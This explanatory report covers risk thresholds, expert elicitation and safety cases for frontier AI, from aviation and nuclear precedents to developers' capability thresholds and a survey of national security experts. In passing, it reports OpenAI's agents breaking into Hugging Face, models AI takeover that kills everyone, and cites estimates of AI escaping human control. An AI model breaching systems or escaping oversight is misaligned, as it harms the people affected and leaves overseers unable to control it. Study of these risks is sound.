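# Eliciting risk thresholds and probabilities from experts for safety-case decisions

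## Estimates, thresholds and safety cases

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges, from people who know a subject. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure before the decision must be made, such as how a store of nuclear waste will behave over thousands of years, or how hard an earthquake could shake a planned dam. More recently, people have begun to ask for such estimates about advanced AI systems, whose most worrying potential harms have mostly never happened.

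Someone who must decide whether a system is safe enough needs an estimate of how likely the harm is and a threshold for how likely it may be before somebody has to change or stop the system. Interviewers often ask experts for both in the same interview. Both answers are small probabilities, but they mean different things. A safety case is the document that has to bring the two together.

### The parts of a safety case

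A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question an older approach in which a plant passed if its design followed the rules. Under the newer approach, the developer must explain why the outcome is acceptable, and the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Critics object that this creates false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review. Most practitioners think safety cases work, though Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they do.

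*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual terms for the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test result or field data. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Reviewers also use the term defeater for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

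A hypothetical company wants to offer a chat model to the public. One of its claims is that the model will not give a novice working help with a biological weapon. Its evidence is a report from outside testers, who spent 2,000 hours trying to get such help past the model's filters and failed. The argument is that these testers were at least as skilled and persistent as the people the company worries about, so those people would fail too. A reviewer then notices that all the testers wrote in English. The filters may work worse in other languages, and that is a defeater. The company can repeat the tests in Arabic and Mandarin, restrict the service to English, or leave the doubt unresolved and admit that it is less sure of the claim.

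In this small example, somebody has already had to judge that the testers were as good as real attackers. A fuller case needs harder judgements about how many people would try, how many of those who got help would succeed in the laboratory, and how many other people would die. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, noted in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history, and their systems may fail in ways that nobody has seen. Lee and colleagues add that a model's abilities are discovered only after training, and that a supplier may change the model after the safety case is finished.

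Rare harms are also hard to estimate from experience, even for old technologies. If a harm has an annual probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent years without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To support a figure of 1 in 10 million a year from the record alone, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, an operator would therefore need about 30 million years without the harm. Running 30 million machines for one year would provide the same evidence if they failed independently, but copies of one AI model share the same flaws. Someone has to decide long before such a record exists, and will be relying on judgement whether or not anyone writes it down.

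### Three numbers in one sentence

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a large model that anyone with a free account can use. They define unacceptable risk, for illustration, as a probability of 1 in 10 million or more a year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Separately, they ask the developer to state how confident it is that each claim in the case is true. With two invented figures added, the result might read like this:

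*The developer puts the chance that this model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths at 2 in 100 million a year, compares that with a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, and is 90 percent confident that the risk is below the limit.*

The risk estimate is a stated probability that a specified harm occurs in a specified period, in this example 2 in 100 million. The risk threshold is the probability of that harm above which the developer, or a regulator, judges the risk unacceptable, here 1 in 10 million. The confidence is the probability that a claim in the safety case is true. Here the claim is that the estimate is below the threshold, and the confidence is 90%.

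Confidence is the quantity people most often misread. If the estimated risk is 2 in 100 million and the threshold is 1 in 10 million, confidence is the probability that the estimate would still be below the threshold if it were free of mistakes, such as an overlooked route to the harm or a flawed test. Confidence of 90 percent means a 10 percent chance that the claim is false, not a 10 percent chance of disaster. If the claim is false, the risk could be slightly or enormously above the threshold.

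That remaining 10 percent still matters a great deal. Suppose that if the claim is false the annual risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.9 × 2/100,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000, or about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong. A developer who reports a tiny estimate and keeps quiet about confidence has therefore left out the part that may decide the matter. (Assessors build up a figure for confidence from their doubts about the separate steps of the argument.)

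### Probability for things that happen once

On one common view, a probability is a frequency, as when a die shows six in about one throw out of six. It may therefore seem odd to give a probability to an event that has never happened and can happen only once. A particular AI model goes on sale only once, so there are no repeated trials to count.

Elicitation relies on the other common view, in which a probability is a degree of belief. An analyst can measure that belief by offering the expert a choice between two ways to win the same prize. In one, the expert wins if a certain accident happens this year. In the other, the expert wins if a ball drawn blind from an urn of 100 balls, 5 of them red, is red. If the expert has no preference, their probability for the accident is 5 percent. If they prefer the urn, their probability is lower, and the analyst removes red balls until they have no preference.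 For a probability of 1 in 10 million, the urn would need 10 million balls, and people may have no intuition for a chance that small.

Degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone would pay 60 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if an accident happens, and 60 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if it does not. This person would pay £1.20 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return £1. To avoid such sure losses, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, and similar arguments give the other laws of probability. These laws also determine how much beliefs must change with new evidence. If an expert gives an accident odds of 1 to 99, and then sees a warning sign that is four times as likely when an accident is coming as when it is not, the odds become 4 to 99, a probability of just under 4 percent.

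Under these rules, two experts can look at the same evidence and state different probabilities without either making an error of logic. This is a weakness if one wants a single correct number, but it does not make the numbers arbitrary. One event will seldom show whether "5 percent" was a good answer, but with a few hundred such answers from the same person, we can check whether the events happened about one time in twenty once the questions have resolved.

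### What can be wrong, and what can only be chosen

A probability estimate can be wrong about the world. If experts give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of a large set of accidents and one in fifty of them happens, the experts were wrong. A record of accidents, or of years without them, cannot prove a threshold false, because a threshold expresses a choice about how much risk to accept, in return for what, and who should bear it. People can still criticize that choice as reckless, unfair to those who bear the risk, or out of line with what the same society tolerates from dams and chemical plants, which is one of the sources from which regulators derive such limits.

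Expertise in estimating a risk does not carry over to setting a threshold for it. A virologist knows more than most people about how hard it is to grow a pathogen, but has no special authority on how many deaths a year the public should accept. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes setting risk thresholds as a matter of normative trade-offs, to be discussed among many parties.

Ordinary language blurs the difference between a risk estimate and a risk threshold. Suppose two experts both call a system too risky. One puts the annual chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and would accept 1 in 10,000. Her colleague puts it at 1 in a million and would accept 1 in 10 million. A careful study then persuades both that the true figure is about 1 in 100,000. She drops her objection, and he becomes more opposed. Someone who had asked them only whether the risk was acceptable would have recorded agreement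 before the study and been unable to explain why they disagreed after it.

### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines

A risk threshold, as in the example above, names a harm and a probability. AI developers more often use a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which they must apply more scrutiny or stronger safeguards to a model. "Can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen" is a capability threshold. Testers can check whether a model has this ability without knowing how many people would misuse it. However, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, ability alone leaves out the circumstances of use, which may make the same model more or less harmful. Some developers and governments also set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to measure but serves at best as a first filter, since small models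 can be dangerous and large ones harmless.

A red line is, strictly, a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the safeguards or benefits. An ordinary capability threshold is more permissive, because a model can exceed it and still go on sale with better protection. Writers do not always use "red line" in the strict sense. Buhl and colleagues use "capability red lines" for the levels that their imagined developer must show the model to be below. The evidence they list includes a consultation of experts to set those levels, with the method and the experts' names.

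Developers' published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks, rely mainly on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists these thresholds first among the elements shared by twelve companies' policies. The leading developers' 2026 revisions still rely mainly on them.

Google DeepMind describes version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, as "built primarily around capability thresholds". It calls these thresholds "critical capability levels" and has a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe. When a model reaches a critical level, the company requires a safety case showing that it has reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The framework lists factors for judging what is acceptable, including how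 well the safeguards work and what rival models already offer, but gives no probability. The company was still assessing models against both tiers in October, as its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has a table of "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For that threshold, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Whoever judges the argument must decide how large an increase in likelihood counts as significant.

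OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, comes closer to a risk threshold than anything in the other companies' policies. It counts a single incident as severe if it involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but OpenAI does not say what probability of such an incident would be too high. The framework's "risk tiers" describe what a model can do, so they are also capability thresholds, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached one by "a holistic judgment".

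OpenAI has since had to apply the upper threshold, Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), it said that test results and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), it concluded that Astra met the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it, so reaching Critical does not automatically block a release. Between those dates, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way, though the September post still linked to the 2025 version.

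Capability thresholds let a company avoid naming the probability of harm it would accept, but it still has to estimate risk. A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for biological and similar weapons when it gives poorly or moderately resourced attackers enough uplift (extra chance of success or extra harm due to the AI) to add "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so nobody can tell whether a model has reached this level without at least a rough risk estimate. Thresholds that don't involve a probability can also be hard to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Buhl and colleagues insist that a developer that can show its model is below every threshold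 must still argue that the thresholds are set so that a model below them is safe enough to deploy.

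## What a numerical risk threshold must specify and how it is derived

A rule that AI may have at most a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe could not be applied, because it does not specify which AI systems or what period the 1 percent covers. A company might take it to mean 1 percent for each model it sells, and a regulator might take it to mean 1 percent for all the AI in the world until 2100. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits used in several older industries to see what such a rule must specify. The table combines the choices discussed in that paper with the unit of risk and the treatment of safeguards.

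| What to specify | Possible choices |
|---|---|
| Harm and its size | At least 1,000 deaths from one event; $1 billion of damage; human extinction |
| Period | An hour of use; a year; until 2050 |
| Unit | One model; one company; all AI systems; one exposed person |
| Place | One country; the whole world |
| Cause | Harm from direct use of a model; indirect effects as well |
| Baseline | All risk of the harm; only the risk that the model adds |
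| Safeguards | Risk before safeguards; risk that remains after them |

### Converting between periods and units

If a harm has probability *p* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose one expert would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050, and another would accept 2 percent a year. Spread evenly over 24 years, 1 percent is about 0.04 percent a year, so the second expert would accept nearly fifty times as much annual risk as the first. Over 25 years, 2 percent a year comes to about 40 percent. The annual figure can still mislead if the danger is not spread evenly, for example if most of it falls in the two or three years after a particular kind of AI arrives.

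A limit for one person also differs from a limit for a population. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 in a million annual risk of death for each person could mean about 8,000 separate fatal accidents every year. It could also mean a 1 in a million chance each year that everyone dies at once, and no deaths otherwise. Each person runs the same risk in both cases, but few people would find them equally acceptable. Regulators therefore often set one limit for individual risk and another for societal risk, which is the chance that a single event kills a group of people.

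A threshold must also specify which dangers it covers. The US rocket-launch regulator used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches from debris, 30 from toxic gas and 30 from blast. In 2016 it replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three dangers combined. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100, but anyone who compared the old limit for toxic gas with the new combined limit would wrongly conclude that the rule had become about three times as lenient.

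Where people already cause a harm without AI, as with cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the risk that AI adds. They want to express this limit in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline for measuring added risk is less clear. If each company compares its new model with its rivals' latest ones, every release may add very little risk while the total keeps climbing.

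Safeguards can determine whether a model meets a risk threshold. If a model carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year without filters and 1 in 100,000 with them, it meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year only with the filters. The lower estimate depends on how well the filters work, so it needs separate evidence.

### Precedents in aviation and nuclear power

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators copied their numerical risk thresholds from other industries or countries. The most often quoted threshold comes from aviation. In 1988 guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing".

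The limit of one in a billion per hour applies to a single function, such as flight control, not to the whole aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) explains that engineers analyse each function of an aircraft and set its acceptable failure probability according to how critical it is. European guidance on the same requirement gives the reasoning behind the number. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, so in a new design the probability of a serious accident from all such failures should be no more than 1 in 10 million per hour. Regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion per hour for each.

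The aviation limit is per hour, which would be a poor unit for AI. If people used a chatbot for 100 million hours a day, and each hour carried a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, they could expect a catastrophe every ten days.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties its safety goals to risks that people already face. For an average person near a nuclear power plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population of the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the goal for prompt deaths is 1 in 2 million a year, and it becomes stricter if other accidents kill fewer people. The NRC issued the goals as a policy statement rather than a regulation,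 and uses them mainly to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements.

Britain has two risk limits, with a region between them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, set out this scheme in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to its guidance on major industrial hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still applies the scheme. Koessler and colleagues report that, under it, the risk of a plant killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

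Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a plant has 1,000 neighbours, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of being killed by it. A filter that halves this risk for 20 years would prevent a tenth of a death on average. If the regulator values a prevented death at £2 million, the filter is worth £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter at £300,000, but ALARP would probably require it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £20 million, the operator could refuse to install it. The law does not define the point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and critics have called the rule vague, overcautious and bad for innovation.

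HSE did not intend its nuclear limits to apply to every industry. In the nuclear document, now on ONR's website, HSE noted that other industries were adopting the approach but not necessarily the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. HSE later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and most commenters on the draft approved.

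Regulators agree fairly well on limits for individual risk, and many use 1 in a million a year. For a single event that kills 1,000 people, however, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The most lenient limit was a British one for transporting dangerous substances, and the strictest was a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels. A threshold for AI catastrophes could therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 depending on which precedent it followed.

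At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss such precedents. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants objected that AI is too new to have a record like aviation's and has countless uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a good reason to start discussing a limit for AI early, but it doesn't justify any particular number.

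### Preferences, costs and benefits

Some regulators have looked instead at the risks people accept in ordinary life. HSE, for example, considered the risk of driving. However, drivers choose to drive, get most of the benefit themselves and can lower their risk by slowing down in the rain. Someone who dies in an epidemic started with an AI system's help may never have used the system. Applying a threshold based on driving to AI therefore requires an argument that addresses consent and benefit. Researchers can also ask people directly what risk they would accept, but the answers may depend on how the question is worded.

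Cost-benefit analysis makes the comparison explicit, but few regulators have attempted it systematically. Koessler and colleagues cite shipping as an exception. Maritime regulators calculated how much economic benefit, measured by company revenue, aviation produced for each death it risked, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. The method would suit AI poorly, since much of the benefit of, say, a scientific discovery never appears in the revenue of the company whose model helped to make it.

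Whoever calculates the threshold also has to decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and whether it is worse to block a safe system or release a dangerous one. A more cautious society would set a stricter threshold from the same evidence.

### An economic calculation of the largest acceptable risk

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the growth that AI might bring. Growiec and Prettner (*The Economics of p(doom)*, 2026) imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must choose between two futures. In one, people stay in control and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, roughly its historical rate. In the other, AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone immediately, with probability *p*, or makes consumption grow by 30 percent a year forever.

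The planner needs a way to turn consumption into welfare. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula,

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the least a person can survive on. The number θ measures risk aversion, which here also means how fast extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C. The planner adds up welfare over all future years and counts each year's welfare about 3 percent less than the year before. Call the total W₀ without the takeover and W₁ with a successful one. Extinction counts as zero, so the gamble is worth (1 − p) × W₁, and the planner is indifferent when

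p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

The middle column of the table shows the largest acceptable *p* for three values of θ. The last column uses the same formula with a different starting level of consumption.

| Risk aversion θ | Growiec and Prettner's result | If people today consume 50 times the survival level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The acceptable risk depends much more on risk aversion (θ) than on the other main assumptions. Raising θ from 1 to 2, within the range that Growiec and Prettner take from empirical studies, cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of about 40,000. With θ held at 1.5, they tried growth rates from 5 to 40 percent and discount rates from 0.2 to 5 percent, and the acceptable risk stayed between about 0.05 and 0.3 percent.

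This is because welfare has a ceiling when θ is above 1. At θ = 1.5, welfare cannot exceed 2 however much people consume. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation, people today are already at about 1.99, so even unlimited consumption could add only half a percent, too little to justify risking everything. At θ = 1 there is no ceiling, and enough growth can justify accepting a risk close to 50%.

How near people already are to the ceiling depends on another assumption, the ratio of starting consumption to the survival level. The published results correspond to a ratio of about 47,000, which looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a multiple of the survival level. With a ratio of 50, the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 rises about thirtyfold, as the last column shows. The figure of 0.28 percent is therefore much less reliable than its two decimal places suggest, even for someone who accepts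 the rest of the model.

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, in line with most studies of individual behaviour. They acknowledge that the formula uses the same θ for spreading consumption over time and for gambling with extinction, and there is no strong reason why one number should describe both. They also set aside the possibility that AI would prevent other disasters, which would make the gamble more attractive. The result is a limit on a single gamble, taken once by the whole world. A regulator would have to decide how to divide it up before applying it to one company's model for one year.

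### What the law has fixed so far

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the circumstances of use. In their published frameworks, the companies have mostly chosen capabilities.

Companies may sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that signatories must model systemic risks, which means working out how a model could lead to large-scale harm. Signatories must also define risk tiers and explain when they would accept a risk, but they choose the tiers themselves and may define them by model capabilities.

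California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the harm in a risk threshold but not the probability. California also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a minimum standard common to all developers.

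Levy and Perl find the same gap in the main regulatory frameworks of Europe, the United States and China. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and that engineers then test whether a system meets it. Touzet and colleagues similarly suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts check the models, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance. Both proposals keep the choice of an acceptable risk away from the people who measure it. However, Levy and Perl's tests cover only accidental failures, so they could not show whether a model stays below a limit for deliberate attacks.

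### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so it cannot restrict a model for an ability that turns out to be harmless. It can also measure different dangers in the same unit. If a company expresses its limits for both cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths, it can notice when it is spending heavily on the smaller risk. A limit also leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule prescribing today's methods would soon be out of date.

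A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company with a finished and expensive model to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But the company can still choose optimistic assumptions until its risk estimate falls below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that outside assessors make the estimates, or that different people estimate the separate steps of an attack, so that nobody can aim for a particular total. Regulators may also have to make their own estimates.

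Koessler and colleagues worry most that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. One reason is the lack of past incidents. Another is that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. People will also disagree about the value of a life or of future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already settle such questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

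They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set their capability thresholds. The company first chooses a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which breaks the harm down into steps, each with its own probability, and looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold.

Suppose a company accepts an added risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year that someone uses its model in an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. It believes that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in a million chance of success without AI. A model that can summarize textbooks might raise each group's chance to 5 in a million. The added risk is then 10 × 4 in a million, or 1 in 25,000, which is within the limit. A model that can correct mistakes in laboratory work might raise each group's chance to 50 in a million, which adds about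 1 in 2,000 and exceeds the limit. So the company makes "can correct mistakes in laboratory work" its capability threshold. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from getting help, the added risk falls to about 1 in 20,000 and the company can release the model.

Testers then need to check only for the ability, but the result still depends on the guesses. If a hundred groups a year make the attempt rather than ten, even the model that summarizes textbooks exceeds the limit. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, before it goes ahead.

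### Converting companies' thresholds into expected harm

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried the conversion in the other direction. They started from the capability thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published and asked how much harm each would allow, so that outsiders could compare the companies on one scale. For each kind of attack they calculated

expected harm = N × P × h,

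where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the result with AI minus the result without it, added up over all kinds of attack. If AI raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 and the success rate from 5 to 8 percent, and each success costs $2 million, expected harm rises from $100 million to $240 million a year, and AI accounts for $140 million.

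For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They used the $1 billion figure in the state laws as a rough benchmark, although it applies to a single incident and their estimate is an annual total. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5 percent of what unrestricted public access would allow.

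The $68 billion estimate is weak evidence about actual harm. Apart from the worldwide total, most of the inputs are Anterola and colleagues' assumptions, and they did not account for AI helping defenders. Nearly three quarters of the estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. Even if defensive AI prevented all of those losses, about $18 billion would remain, and public access would still exceed the benchmark.

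The minimum threshold they finally propose for cyberattacks is based on capability and doesn't depend on the dollar figure, though the calculation of expected harm gives a reason to care about it. A model reaches the threshold when it can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts in a test reported in April 2026, and in 6 of 10 in a later test.

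For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues used the same formula, dividing P into six stages, from planning an attack to evading detection. An attacker must get through every stage, so P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If attackers succeed at one stage only 1 time in 100, P can't exceed 1 percent, however much an AI system helps with the rest. AI has so far helped most with information, while the hardest stages require materials and practical skill. But attackers can complete some stages by several routes, so an estimate of P based on only one route will be too low.

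They did not go on to calculate a number, because they had no reliable values to put into the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the record provides no usable figure for N. Nobody has observed how often attackers get through all the stages, and the number of deaths per attack is hypothetical. Cyber researchers can correct a bad estimate against thousands of recorded break-ins, but biologists have no such record, so the probabilities would have to come from expert judgement. No one had yet published a set of probabilities that covered every stage, started from an explicit baseline without AI and had support across several companies. There was also no test that covered the whole process, that other organisations could repeat and that the best models had not already mastered.

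Anterola and colleagues could therefore only describe the threshold they would want. It would be crossed if a computer simulation combining experts' estimates showed that AI had raised P by more than a preset factor, perhaps two, with most of the increase in the hardest stages. Such a factor would still not limit the risk itself, because doubling a chance of 1 in 1 billion matters far less than doubling a chance of 1 in 1,000, and without a baseline nobody knows which case applies.

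## How far apart experts' stated thresholds are

Somebody must choose a risk threshold before a company can derive capability thresholds from it. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked people who work on national security how much risk of an AI catastrophe society should accept. Some answered less than 1 percent, others 20 percent or more, and about a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit.

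### The survey of national security practitioners

IST recruited people for the survey described in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) by sending 350 invitations through professional networks and asking participants to suggest others. Between April 30 and July 15, 111 people completed the questionnaire, 16 of them in an interview and the rest online. Participants received $150 each. The group was entirely US-based and included retired generals and former under secretaries. Eighty-seven percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

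The sample was not random, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably overrepresents people who already saw AI as an important policy issue. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The percentages are better evidence about these 111 people than about national security officials in general.

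IST asked respondents to choose a range for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading the world in AI. The largest group, 35 percent of respondents, put the limit below 1 percent. Another 26 percent put it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who put it at 20 percent or higher. A further 24 percent said they were too uncertain to specify a limit, and the remaining 15 percent or so presumably chose between 1 and 5 percent.

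The most permissive respondents would therefore accept at least 20 times as much risk as the strictest. The gap could be far larger, because "below 1 percent" covers both 0.9 percent and 1 in a million. Every industrial limit in the previous section would fall in that range, so the survey cannot show whether an expert wants AI to be as safe as a nuclear plant or a thousand times less safe.

Elsewhere, the survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. If respondents used the same definition here, a limit of 1 percent allows 100,000 expected deaths and a limit of 20 percent allows 2 million.

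### Comparing people's limits with their own estimates

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, reports that 40 percent of respondents put the chance at 5 percent or more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's estimate with their own limit. Only 56 people had given a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45 percent gave an estimate in a higher range than their limit, 16 percent in the same range, and 39 percent in a lower one. The first two figures add up to the survey's headline result, that 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit.

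The 61 percent in the press release is 34 of 56 people, but the release doesn't mention that base. Those 34 are 31 percent of everyone who took part. If the participants outside the 56 had also given definite answers, the share could have been anywhere from 31 to 80 percent. A heading in the survey's appendix makes a stronger claim than the headline, that "most" experts put the risk above their limit, but only 45 percent of the 56 did.

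It is also unclear whether the two questions covered the same size of disaster and the same period. The likelihood question asked about 10 million deaths by 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not print the questionnaire, and they mention no death toll or date when they describe the question about limits. If an expert gave an annual limit or had a smaller disaster in mind, that limit cannot be compared with the likelihood estimates.

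They also describe the question about limits in two ways. In the main text, it concerns the most risk that society should accept, but in the caption to the chart of answers, it concerns the level of risk at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. A respondent might choose "1 to 5 percent" for both the limit and the estimate. If the range is where risk becomes unacceptable, this person thinks the risk is already unacceptable. If it contains the most they would accept, they might have a limit of 4 percent and an estimate of 2 percent, and find the risk acceptable. Nine of the 56 gave matching ranges, so the share who think the risk exceeds their limit could be anywhere from 45 to 61 percent.

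The estimate also covers catastrophes caused by anybody's AI, while the limit concerns risk taken for the sake of American leadership. An official might put the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent if the United States leads and 12 percent if China does, and set a limit of 5 percent. IST would count this official among those who find the risk too high, yet the official has a good reason to keep pursuing leadership. A policymaker therefore can't treat all of the 61 percent as favouring a stop. Other answers do suggest some caution, since respondents on the whole preferred a balance between speed and safety that leaned slightly towards safety.

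Later accounts of the survey are also imprecise about which harm it asked about. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead author as saying at the launch event that over half of respondents put the risk of a catastrophe from humans losing control of AI at or above the acceptable level. The original question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, and many respondents were probably thinking of weapons rather than loss of control, since 72 percent had ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. IST had asked separately for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the median answer was 33 percent. The press release misreported this as 33 percent of respondents expecting it to happen.

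IST closed the survey shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. News like that could raise people's risk estimates without changing how much risk they consider acceptable, so the comparison may be out of date.

### What a wider group of experts agreed on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey that covered more countries and asked many more questions about thresholds, but did not ask anyone to state a threshold as a number. The OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. About a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly agree).

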